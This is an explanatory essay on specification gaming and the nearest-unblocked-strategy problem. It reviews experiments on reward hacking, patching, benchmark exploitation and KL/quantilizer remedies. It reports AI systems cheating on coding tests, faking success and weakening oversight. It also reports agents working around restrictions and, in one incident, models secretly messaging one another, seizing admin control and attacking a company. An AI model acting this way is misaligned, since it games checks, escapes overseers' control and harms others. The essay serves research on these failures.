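Yudkowsky's story is about changes to a score, but designers can also change the environment. Dharna and colleagues divide their cases by which of the two is at fault. In some, the score rewards the wrong thing, and researchers generally have to revise it. In others, the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint, so researchers fix the environment instead. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough to cover both kinds.

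One case shows how fuzzy the distinction is. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run outside the area where they had control, so the game's own computer player took over and fought well on their behalf. The researchers changed the boundary so that the computer player no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the same behaviour under flawed scores if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for the handover.

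In theory the two repairs can be equivalent, since removing an option affects the system's choice in the same way as an unlimited penalty. In practice penalties are finite and can be too small. Suppose a win is worth 100 points, the agents win 20% of battles by themselves, and the computer player wins 80%. Running away then gains the agents 60 points on average, and any smaller penalty would fail to stop it. A penalty also works only when something detects the handover. With the new boundary, the agents gain nothing by leaving, even if nothing detects it.

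Environment patches can themselves create new options. In a hide-and-seek game with simulated physics, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the play area with walls and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Hiders later learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use them. Apparently these were the same walls the researchers had added.

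This only weakly resembles a nearest unblocked strategy, because running away and removing ramps have little in common except that both keep the hiders hidden. The game's most famous exploit, "surfing" on top of boxes, was used by the seekers, whom the patch had not restricted. Hide-and-seek is better evidence that a complicated environment contains many flaws than that fixing one flaw leads agents to a similar one.

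It is also doubtful that the StarCraft agents learned the boundary trick after researchers patched the shield trick, in which the agents let wounded enemies regenerate their shields so that they could earn points for damaging them again. Dharna and colleagues present the tricks in that order, but Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, places the boundary trick in the first experiments, which didn't use the extra rewards that the shield trick exploited.

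Patching the score sometimes works. A programmer training an agent to play *Pokémon Red* rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. In the first town, the agent stayed in an area with animated flowers, water and people, because the animations kept producing new screens. The programmer raised how much a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. A penalty for staying near the flowers would probably have sent it to the water. The higher threshold worked because it stopped rewarding the small changes that had made all the animations score well.

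The penalties in *Countdown-Code* also reduced exploits outside the training environment. As the researchers increased the penalty for a 7-billion-parameter model, its rate of exploits fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. So penalising particular behaviours can also teach a model to avoid exploits that the penalty doesn't cover, although some remained.

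Developers have also had success with environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of a language model, describes agents that were supposed to repair software from a bug report but went looking for the published fix. The developers set a separate "hack agent" to search their training environments for such leaks. It found many that they had not seen during training and that their existing cleanup had missed. They closed these and reran the agent until it could find no successful exploit in any of the environments, so the process ended, at least for that agent.

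These cases suggest that where designers put a patch matters less than whether it removes what made the behaviour score well. An environment patch leaves the scoring unchanged, which is fine if the scoring is right, as with points for winning a battle. If the scoring is wrong, the incentive to misbehave remains. For instance, if designers had turned off shield regeneration, agents would still have earned points for damage, so they would have had the same incentive to exploit any other way for an enemy to recover.

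### A different mechanism or a different pattern

Two problems can have the same mechanism but different patterns over time. The mechanism is whatever makes the system choose a bad option in a given round, and the pattern is how the failures in different rounds relate to one another.

If the programmers in the happiness story could write a score that matched V exactly, there would be neither specification gaming nor nearest unblocked strategies. If they kept their first score and never patched it, the AI would still game the specification by giving people heroin, but this would not be a nearest unblocked strategy because there would be no patch to get around. The nearest unblocked strategy problem therefore looks like a special case of specification gaming with the same mechanism, at least for a system that treats its patches as part of its goal.

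Those who see the nearest unblocked strategy problem as just repeated specification gaming have to concede that the general concept leaves out most of what makes this case worth predicting. It gives no reason to look for the next failure close to the last one. It also concerns what the system does with a score, so it does not cover how the designers' choice of patches filters the failures they see.

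The difference in pattern affects even the advice drawn from the general theory. Wang and colleagues blame the exploitation of proxies partly on "static evaluation" and recommend evaluators that change along with the system. They also urge developers to move beyond "ad-hoc behavioral patches". Patches and updated evaluators both leave gaps in the proxy, so it is hard to see from a single round why updating the evaluator should be better. An updated evaluator can correct many related options at once, but this advantage shows only over several rounds.

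## What do experiments with repeated patching show?

To find out how failures in successive rounds are related, researchers have to patch an exploit, let the optimizer continue, and record what it does next. They also need an equally long comparison run without patches, because an optimizer that keeps searching will usually find new exploits anyway. Without that comparison, they can't tell which exploits the patches caused.

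### SocioHack: exploits turned into patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, from June 2026, observes that regulations look a lot like reward functions. Both list measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave much of the intention unstated. The researchers built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, and trained a language model to score highly in them.

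Thirty-two of the rule systems are historical, based on real regulations whose loopholes people exploited until the authorities closed them, such as US rules on insider trading. The researchers removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and checked how many the model rediscovered. Another 20 systems are synthetic and contain planted loopholes. The last 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model gets less help from training data about real institutions.

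The trained model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2025. In each iteration it reads the rules, the scoring table and all the patches so far, then writes six plans in prose. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions from a hidden list each plan involves, what would follow from them, and how many points the plan earns. Plans that break a patch get no reward, while each of the others gets a reward based on its rank among the six, plus half a point if it beats the best score so far. Gemini then writes a patch against each successful exploit. A standard run has ten iterations, producing 60 plans.

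Here the patches belong to the score itself, as in Yudkowsky's story. The model gains nothing by breaking one unless Gemini fails to notice.

The researchers compared training the model with two ways of prompting it without training. In one-shot sampling, the model writes all 60 plans in a single pass and is given no patches for earlier exploits. In repeated prompting, it is given the growing list of patches but is not trained on its rewards. The percentages below are recall, the average share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited.

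| Method | Trained? | Patched? | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-shot sampling | No | No | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | No | Yes | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best on the historical rules, and about 91% of the exploits it found there matched a known loophole. On the fictional rules, one-shot sampling beat it by more than eight points.

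The researchers did not train a model without patches, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of patching. The 18-point gap between the table's last two rows on the historical rules measures what training adds when patches are already in place. A model trained without patches might have found more, fewer, or different loopholes.

The effect of the patches is easier to see in an untrained model. Writing 60 plans at once is no different for such a model from writing them in ten batches of six, so the first two rows should differ only because of the patches. With patches, recall was 11 points lower on the historical rules, 10 points lower on the fictional ones and 2 points higher on the synthetic ones. In general, a growing list of prohibitions did not lead this model to find a wider range of loopholes.

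Recall is also a poor measure of rerouting. A plan that falls just outside a patch will often exploit the same historical loophole as the plan before it, and then it adds nothing to recall. A model could therefore move from each blocked exploit to its closest variant for a hundred iterations without increasing recall.

Conversely, one plan can exploit many loopholes. In an environment about air fares, one plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes. The traveller would book a cheaper ticket to somewhere beyond the real destination and get off at the connection, taking only hand luggage because checked bags would go on to the final stop. The plan also kept the traveller's frequent-flyer account off the booking, which makes the pattern harder for the airline to spot.

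Across the historical rules, the trained model's first exploit already matched 44% of the known loopholes on average, nearly three quarters of the final recall. There was no earlier exploit to patch at that point, so most of the headline result looks like one-shot gaming. The other 17 percentage points came later, when the model had both more training and more patches.

### Twenty times the penalty

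The scoring tables also deduct points for bad outcomes. In a social media environment, for example, they deduct 10 points for removed content and 100 for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied all these deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and repeated the training on all the historical rules. Larger deductions delayed the first successful exploit, but recall stayed largely flat.

The deductions are for outcomes, and none is tied to a particular exploit, so this result does not prove that a patched optimizer always finds a way around. Suppose an exploit earns 200 points and carries a 1% risk of suspension. It is worth 199 points on average at the normal deduction rate and 180 at 20 times that rate. If the risk is 20%, the same exploit is worth 180 points at the normal rate and loses 200 at the higher one. Raising the deductions therefore makes high-risk exploits unprofitable but only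 slightly reduces the value of low-risk ones. Recall was also much the same when the deductions were zero, so they were not preventing much.

The researchers also ran a smaller experiment that bears on overoptimization. In three of the historical environments, where average recall had been 70%, they tried several ways of restraining the training itself. One was a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. In the scaling laws for reward models, V falls as this distance grows, so if overoptimization were producing the exploits, the penalty should have reduced them. With the penalty, recall stayed between 67% and 73%, within about one loophole in thirty of the original average. Making the model's choice of words less random lowered recall to 57%. The experiment covered only three environments and ten iterations, so it can't rule out overoptimization, but a model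 that has changed little from the original still seems to find most of the loopholes.

### A hundred iterations

For five of the historical environments, the researchers extended training from ten iterations to 100.

| Environment | Exploits found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed in the last iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
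| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Exploits kept accumulating until the end of the experiment, and late ones often reused an old mechanism in more compliant wording, as in the drug patent and credit card environments. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* explains that many patches addressed the visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism alone. The nearest unblocked strategy problem predicts this pattern, which is the paper's best evidence for successive rerouting.

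However, the researchers describe the resemblance without counting how many late exploits resembled the one just blocked or measuring how close they were. Selection could also produce much the same result. Suppose the model writes many variants of one idea, with or without patches. Once Gemini rejects every variant that breaks a patch, the remaining successes will all be variants whose wording complies with the patches, even if the model's habits haven't changed. A run without patches would help separate these explanations.

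Patches alone can't raise the best available score, and in the airline and credit card runs the best scores came in the first two iterations. But the best procurement score came at iteration 50 and the best salary cap score at iteration 36, after patches had already blocked earlier exploits. Training must have let the model find plans it had not produced before. Both parts of Yudkowsky's account, the falling scores and the growing option space, therefore appear in these experiments, although they are clearest in different environments.

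The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. The 17% for airline tickets is one plan out of six, so each zero is none out of six. If one plan in ten could still get past all the patches, all six would fail about 53% of the time. The patches may also have blocked honest plans, because with 58 in force an honest plan might well break one. The last iteration alone is therefore poor evidence of whether patching can eventually work.

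The model's exploits in the drug patent environment can also be compared with the history of US drug law. Under a US law on generic drugs, a brand-name company that sues a generic rival can delay the rival's approval for 30 months. The model's first exploit collected several of these delays for one drug, a loophole that Congress closed in 2003. Its next exploit used settlements that pay the rival to delay entering the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later exploits relied on new versions of the same drug, and bills to restrict these were still pending in Congress in 2026.

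These tactics look like a chain of nearest unblocked strategies because they all keep generic drugs off the market, but companies invented them, and the model may have read about them in roughly this order. The fictional rules were meant to reduce the help the model gets from such reading, and training did no better than one-shot sampling on them. That result isn't decisive either, because each fictional environment is built around a planted loophole, and recall can't rise much once a method has found it.

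In a separate test, the researchers pooled the exploits that different methods had found and, without letting anything adapt, patched the most common surviving loophole in each of five rounds. The trained model's exploits survived markedly longer than those from an evolutionary search, which breeds new plans from old ones, even though both kinds took about the same number of patches to block individually. Developing under patches may have made the trained model's exploits harder to patch. The pool also grew more patch-resistant every round through selection, since no exploit in it changed.

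### How reliable are the simulator and the judge?

Gemini 3 Flash simulates the outcomes, writes the patches and checks whether a plan matches a known loophole, so a blind spot in one role may well recur in the others.

The researchers checked Gemini's verdicts on 100 pairs of a plan and a historical amendment. They matched the human verdict on 93 pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 83. In three of the seven errors, Gemini found an exploit in a plan that did what the amendment requires, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. Annotators also accepted about 90% of Gemini's judgments about which actions a plan involved.

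Another worry is that the model learned to produce plans that the simulator overrates instead of plans that exploit the rules. When asked which of two plans would score higher, the model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is only mildly reassuring, because training can push a model toward overrated plans even if it can't pick them out when asked.

The researchers repeated the training with four other open-weight models, which found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, less than the 53.75% the Qwen model had found without training. They don't report how these four models did before training, so it's hard to say how much the training contributed.

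SocioHack is good evidence for one-shot gaming and suggestive evidence for successive rerouting. It can provide little evidence about overoptimization, because the patches keep changing the score.

### Corrections learned from comparisons

A patch in words covers whatever fits the words. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead has a neural network learn the patch from people's preferences. The repaired score after round t is

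Uₜ₊₁ = U + gₜ

where U is the original proxy and gₜ is the learned correction. Yudkowsky's programmers add each penalty to the last version of the score. Here the network learns the whole correction again in every round, from all the comparisons so far, so a later round can undo an earlier mistake.

In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current score and collect examples of its behaviour. They pair these with examples from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and ask which of each pair is better. They then train the network to fit a correction to the answers. Training also keeps the correction small wherever the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, training favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score of the preferred one. The correction therefore works much like a penalty for a fault,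 but nobody has to describe the fault.

The four test tasks have known faults:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What a policy trained on it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles | Has self-driving cars block the on-ramp, so nobody can join and slow the traffic |
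| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

A computer answered the comparisons in place of people, using the true reward and some random error.

In all four tasks, the repaired score produced better policies than the reference. By the end, the method had matched or beaten every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the policy close to the reference. After two repairs it was already doing much better than all of them, except in the traffic task, where it tied with one. Each repair used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The results are averages of only three training runs.

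These results count against any general claim that a patched optimizer moves from one bad option to another. An example with invented numbers, in the style of the paper's miniature cases, shows why.

| Option | U | V, first case | V, second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Reference | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The system first chooses A. People prefer the reference, so the correction lowers A to below 4, and the system moves to B. In the first case, B is the best option, so a single comparison fixes the problem. In the second case, B is better than the reference and the proxy already ranks those two correctly, so the corrections stop and the system never tries C, the best option. Both times the system moves to the next option on its list, as Yudkowsky would predict, and whether the move is harmful depends on what that option is.

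### What follows when the policy stops changing

The theorem guarantees that a policy which has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference only if several conditions hold. The repaired score must agree with every comparison, and people must compare every possible behaviour of the current policy with every possible behaviour of the reference. They must make no mistakes and must judge each behaviour by its regret, meaning how far its choices fall short of the best ones. Exploration must not go beyond these two policies, and the pressures that keep the correction small must fade over time.

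If the policy hasn't changed since the last round, people have already compared it with the reference. The policy is the best one under the repaired score, so its behaviour never scores below the reference's. The repaired score agrees with people's judgements, so people never ranked the policy's behaviour lower either. Their judgements contain no mistakes, so the policy's V is at least as high as the reference's.

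The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing. The experiments also did not meet all its assumptions, because the simulated judge made errors, compared only samples of behaviour and based its comparisons on total reward. If the assumptions held, Yudkowsky's programmers would have some reason to feel safe once their patched system stopped changing.

A stronger guarantee holds for a version with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use. If V is a weighted sum of features that the designers already know, and the world has a limited number of situations and actions, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The average shortfall per round then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds would cut it to about a tenth. The programmers in the happiness story would only need to learn the weights if they had such a list of features, but they don't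 have one.

### Where repair went wrong

The tomato task's grid is simple enough that the researchers could see why some rival methods failed. One of them also learned a correction to the proxy, but it compared the policy only with itself. The robot always headed for the sprinkler, and the judge preferred the trips that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the score of those few tomatoes but never removed the reason for going to the sprinkler, so the robot kept to the same route and never explored the upper half of the grid.

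Another rival method learned the reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward favoured standing on a tomato square, though only the first visit waters the plant, and the robot stayed at one tomato. With more comparisons, the robot's true score went up and down. This happened because small changes in the learned reward could cause large changes in the robot's behaviour, which is a reason to be careful with the word "nearest".

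The researchers also froze the repaired scores and trained new policies on them for longer than they had during the repairs. V stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually fell in the insulin task. Because the score was frozen, the fall is a clear case of overoptimization, even though the proxy had been successfully repaired.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* thus provides evidence that one-shot gaming explains the original faults and that overoptimization explains the later decline with insulin. It provides little evidence of successive rerouting, but the researchers measured how good each round's policy was and did not record whether its faults resembled those of the round before.

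### Deleting an exploit from a prompt

An exploit is easier to remove if people can read it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn a higher reward. Any strategy the second model found was therefore written in English in the prompt.

The experiments used three tasks with faulty rewards. In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions hinted at a wrong answer, and choosing that answer earned the reward. In a task about users with delusional ideas, the model got a higher reward for agreeing with those who trusted AI. In a word puzzle, the model had to link two words through a chain of set phrases and then list as many reasons as possible why its answer might be wrong. An AI grader read the whole response, so honest self-criticism could lower the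 reward.

The optimized prompts usually spelled out the exploit. One for the word puzzle told the model to call every link valid and never to express doubt. Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the instructions behind the exploit and keep the rest. In all three tasks this reduced exploitation and raised the true reward, while the proxy reward fell. The results for the word puzzle were:

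| Prompt | True reward (0 to 1) | Responses that used the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Exploit deleted, with a description of what to look for | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Exploit deleted, with only a general definition of hacking | 0.412 | 43.4% |

When given only the general definition, the editing model left in some instructions, such as one not to include any critique. Its input didn't show that users ask for a critique, so nothing there made the instruction look suspicious. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

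The optimizer didn't run again after the deletion, so the experiment can't show whether it would have found a substitute. Deleting text from a prompt also differs from a usual patch because it leaves the reward unchanged. An optimizer restarted from the edited prompt could write the deleted instruction back in and recover the lost reward. To test whether an optimizer would find a substitute, researchers would have to penalize the original exploit and then resume the search.

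As it stands, the result favours one-shot gaming, because the search found an exploit in a fixed reward and an editor could separate that exploit from the useful instructions and remove it. Overoptimization is harder to assess. True reward was generally lower at the end of optimization than at the start, but we can't tell from those two points whether it rose first.

One of the edited prompts still contains advice that may be a similar exploit to the deleted one. The puzzle asks for set phrases like "fast food", whose meaning goes beyond the separate words. The prompt recommends small words such as "the" as links between any two nouns, and gives "The aircraft" as an acceptable phrase. The editor was told to remove only the instructions that suppressed self-criticism, so this advice remained. Both tricks get weak answers past a lenient grader, and banning one does not prevent the other.

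### Workarounds within a single task

Current models also game their tasks often outside such experiments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at another coding test. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. The research group Transluce looked for false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight in ordinary coding sessions with users, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more.

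These figures measure specification gaming and are not evidence of rerouting by themselves. A failed prohibition is not always evidence of rerouting either. Rogero reproduces an earlier METR result in which a model cheated on 80% of runs with the original prompt and on 80% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat. When the prompt asked it to use only the methods the task's designer intended, it cheated on 95% of runs. The model did not need to find a neighbouring strategy, since it could ignore the request and carry on.

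In other cases the block was real. When the Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

A workaround of this kind is much like the move from heroin to cocaine. If the designers added the restriction because they foresaw the bad behaviour, the restriction counts as a patch, and a similar behaviour that gets around it is a nearest unblocked strategy.

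But the cycle of objections, patches and renewed trust is missing. The agent runs into the restriction and looks for another route within the same task, perhaps within minutes. Its option space needn't grow, and designers who read the record can see the attempt immediately. Some workarounds also simply show competence. An agent that can't reach one website because of a network fault ought to try another, so the purpose of a restriction matters as well as its existence.

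Rogero argues that agents often escalate when one way of cheating is closed, from searching for leaked answers, to looking on GitHub, to looking for copies on other sites, and finally to launching cyberattacks. Each step has happened, but in different incidents involving different companies' models, and no single system went through the whole sequence.

One incident in the same survey does continue after a patch. For more than two months, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It withdrew the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

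The second way of passing messages did the same job as the first, in the same place, and the patch did not block it. It matches successive rerouting more closely than most of the experimental results do, because the developers objected to the first way and repaired the system before the second appeared. But this is a single case with no unpatched run for comparison, and models that had spent two months exploring that system might have found the second route even without the patch.

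## How can one tell which failure is present, and does the remedy change?

After OpenAI's engineers closed one way for its models to pass messages, the models found another, but they might have found it anyway. One bad behaviour, or even two in a row, is compatible with several of the failures compared here. Designers can learn more by changing one thing at a time and watching what the system does next, ideally next to a copy that they leave alone. Five changes are useful:

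- Lower the optimization pressure, for instance by comparing 10 candidates instead of 1,000.
- Add a patch and stop. The designers test the old exploit against the new score but don't let the system search again.
- Add a patch and resume the search.
- Freeze the option space, so that the system gets no new tools or abilities while the designers go on patching.
- Hide the patch. The penalty still lowers the score, but the system can't read the rule behind it.

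The table lists the result each account predicts. It is the author's synthesis and does not come from any single source. "One-shot gaming" here means specification gaming that exploits an isolated flaw.

| Change | Overoptimization | Adversarial Goodhart | One-shot gaming | Nearest unblocked strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the pressure | V rises, if the search had passed the peak | Little change, unless the other agent also searches less | Exploit stays if it was easy to find | Exploit stays if it was easy to find |
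| Patch and stop | One bad output goes, and the rest are as bad as before | Exploit stops or goes into hiding | Exploit stops | Exploit stops |
| Patch and resume | V falls again, through a fault that need not resemble the last | The agent hides the old exploit or prepares another | Exploit stays away | A similar exploit appears, which would have lost without the patch |
| Freeze the options | V settles, perhaps at a low level | The agent can still hide or wait | One patch is enough | Substitutes run out |
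| Hide the patch | No change | More attempts at evasion fail | No change | A similar exploit still appears, after more trial and error |

Patching and stopping is the easiest test to run but the least informative, because two of the accounts predict the same result. Hiding the patch mainly helps identify an adversary, because an agent that wants to get around the designers needs to know what they check, while a neutral optimizer responds to its score whether or not anyone explains it.

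### The happiness options

If the first five options in the happiness table are all available and nobody has patched anything, lowering the optimization pressure barely helps. Even if the AI compared just two options picked at random, at least one would be bad, and every bad option outscores chores, the only good one. The AI would therefore still choose a bad option every time. This counts against overoptimization as the diagnosis.

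If the programmers ban heroin and don't let the AI search again, it can go back to chores, and the ban looks like a complete success. If the search resumes, the AI chooses cocaine. An unpatched copy would still choose heroin, so the ban must have caused the switch. If the options stay fixed, three more bans return the AI to chores permanently. Hiding the first ban makes little difference, because heroin's score still falls to −40 and the AI switches to cocaine once it notices.

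By contrast, the AI would choose the plan to alter people's brains even without a patch. An AI whose search was too weak to find that plan would do less harm, which suggests the failure is overoptimization.

### Ten benchmarks, patched and attacked again

Researchers have run two of the five tests side by side on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It reached a nearly perfect score on nine of ten popular benchmarks. A second agent then patched each benchmark.

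When the researchers reran the original exploits on the patched benchmarks, almost all of them failed. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks, the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four of the ten. Someone who had only rerun the original exploits would have concluded that nearly every patch had worked.

The result rules out an isolated flaw for at least the other six. Overoptimization doesn't explain it well either, since BenchJack's first exploit already earned close to full marks and another could add little until a patch removed the first. Wang, Li and colleagues blame designs in which, for example, the agent and the program that grades it run in the same process. A patch closes one route between the two but leaves them in the same process. This fits the nearest unblocked strategy account, because the old and new exploits score well for the same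 reason.

However, the researchers did not measure how similar the exploits were. BenchJack is also designed to attack and inspects the patched code, so an adversarial explanation fits too. Repeating the experiment with the patches hidden would help separate the two explanations. Hiding the patches would also be informative in SocioHack, where the model reads every patch before it writes a plan. If late exploits still kept close to the patches' wording, selection by the judge would be the more likely cause.

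The researchers continued for three rounds on the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked best. The exploitable share fell each round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on two. This is expected with a fixed option space, since the attacking agent stayed the same, but a stronger agent might still find exploits. The results also provide little evidence about the six benchmarks the researchers left out.

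*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) found substitutes even more often. It grades a language model's answers with rubrics, or lists of criteria, and uses an adversary to look for bad answers that the rubric overrates. After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%), which a second round then patched. Adding these repeated repairs to the training method raised accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%, so it can be worth deliberately searching for new exploits after a repair.

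### Staying close to trusted behaviour

If an exploit does not return after the search resumes, the patch has worked. Designers can sometimes act before the search begins. *Countdown-Code* reports that removing exploits from a model's earlier training examples kept its exploit rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

The remedy for overoptimization is instead to limit the search. One proposal is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions careful people take in the same situation. It ranks these by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It imitates people when q is 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer as q approaches zero.

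No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If the AI picks from the top 10%, an action that people take once in a million cases will come up at most once in 100,000, and the expected hidden harm is at most ten times what it would be under imitation. Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher U with the same limit on every action.

The method suits extremal Goodhart because it allows U to be badly wrong about very rare actions, which are the ones a maximizer tends to choose. *Another view of quantilizers* explains that the method assumes only that U doesn't overrate actions much on average across the trusted distribution.

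Developers of language models more often penalize the KL divergence from the original model. Training then maximizes

average U − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(U/β).

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example that can illustrate both methods. A model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, and its only ranking error is to put the rare answer, C, first.

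| Method | Probability of C | Average V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Highest U | 100% | 0.40 |
| Quantilizer, top 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | Almost 100% | 0.40 |

Both methods can beat the original model and the maximizer, but the KL penalty fails if it is too weak. The form of the penalty also matters. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, warns that an agent that simply adds a term for each action's log-probability to its reward will tend to settle on one action, which may be very bad, and take it every time.

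Quantilizing also protects less when an AI applies it separately to each of many decisions. With q at one eighth, a single action can become 8 times as likely as before, but a pair of actions can become 64 times as likely. An exploit that needs many unusual steps could therefore become much more common.

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether a KL penalty is enough to make a faulty reward safe. It models the proxy reward U as the true utility V plus an error. If V has no upper bound and the error is independent of V and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), relaxing the penalty can raise V without limit.

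If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an enormous U and stay extremely close to the original model, but gain nothing in V. Suppose the error is above a million in one out of a trillion of the original model's answers. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.00015.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, although they thought the errors were probably not independent of V. They note that capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure. A cap wouldn't prevent a move from heroin to cocaine, because both drugs would still score well above chores if the happiness score stopped at 50.

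### Why a close substitute can survive

Both methods make rare behaviour less attractive, but a close substitute for a blocked strategy need not be rare. A quantilizer that imitates people would never rebuild their brains to make them happy, because nobody has ever done that, but it could give them cocaine, which people already give each other.

Suppose the original policy does chores 98% of the time and gives people heroin 1% of the time and cocaine 1% of the time. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% would choose one of the drugs 20% of the time. If its designers banned heroin, it would choose cocaine 10% of the time. The ban would halve how often the AI gives people drugs, just as it would if the AI only imitated people.

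The results for a KL penalty depend on its strength:

| β | Heroin or cocaine before the ban | Cocaine after heroin is banned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 71% | 48% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 5% | 2% |

A penalty too weak to deter the AI from heroin is also too weak to deter it from cocaine, because the two have similar scores and were equally likely in the trusted behaviour. A strong penalty deters it from both without anyone having to describe either. So these methods can help with a nearest unblocked strategy only when the substitute is rare enough in the trusted behaviour, or the penalty strong enough, to outweigh the substitute's score.

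This may partly explain why KL penalties did so little in SocioHack, where the model already knew many of the loopholes before training. The breadth of the search seemed to matter more. Less random wording lowered recall in the same three environments, and more random wording raised it from 70% to 80%.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies another gap: developers usually have only a learned imitation of the people they trust. Keeping an AI close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator amounts to the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". This rule could permit a new drug, because the imitator has no evidence of how people would treat it. A more pessimistic imitator gives the rule "Don't do anything I might never do", which is safer but may leave no permitted action, so the AI has to keep asking people for help.

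*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to the reward estimates instead of keeping the answers close to the original model's. This could lower the score of an unfamiliar drug, but it may not lower the scores of heroin and cocaine, which are both familiar.

None of this deals directly with another agent that games the measure. A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggested paying teachers for passing a threshold on test scores instead of for every extra point, so that good teachers could pass without teaching to the test. The reply pointed out that quantilization works best when there is a fixed amount of "counterfeit performance" among the teachers. If they all exploit the measure as far as they can, picking randomly from the top scorers doesn't protect against the gaming.

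### Allowing only what is known to be good

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky advises having AIs work within categories of approved strategies instead of among all conceivable strategies minus the banned ones. In the happiness example, an AI that may only do chores needs no patches against drugs, and discovering how to alter brains doesn't expand what it may do.

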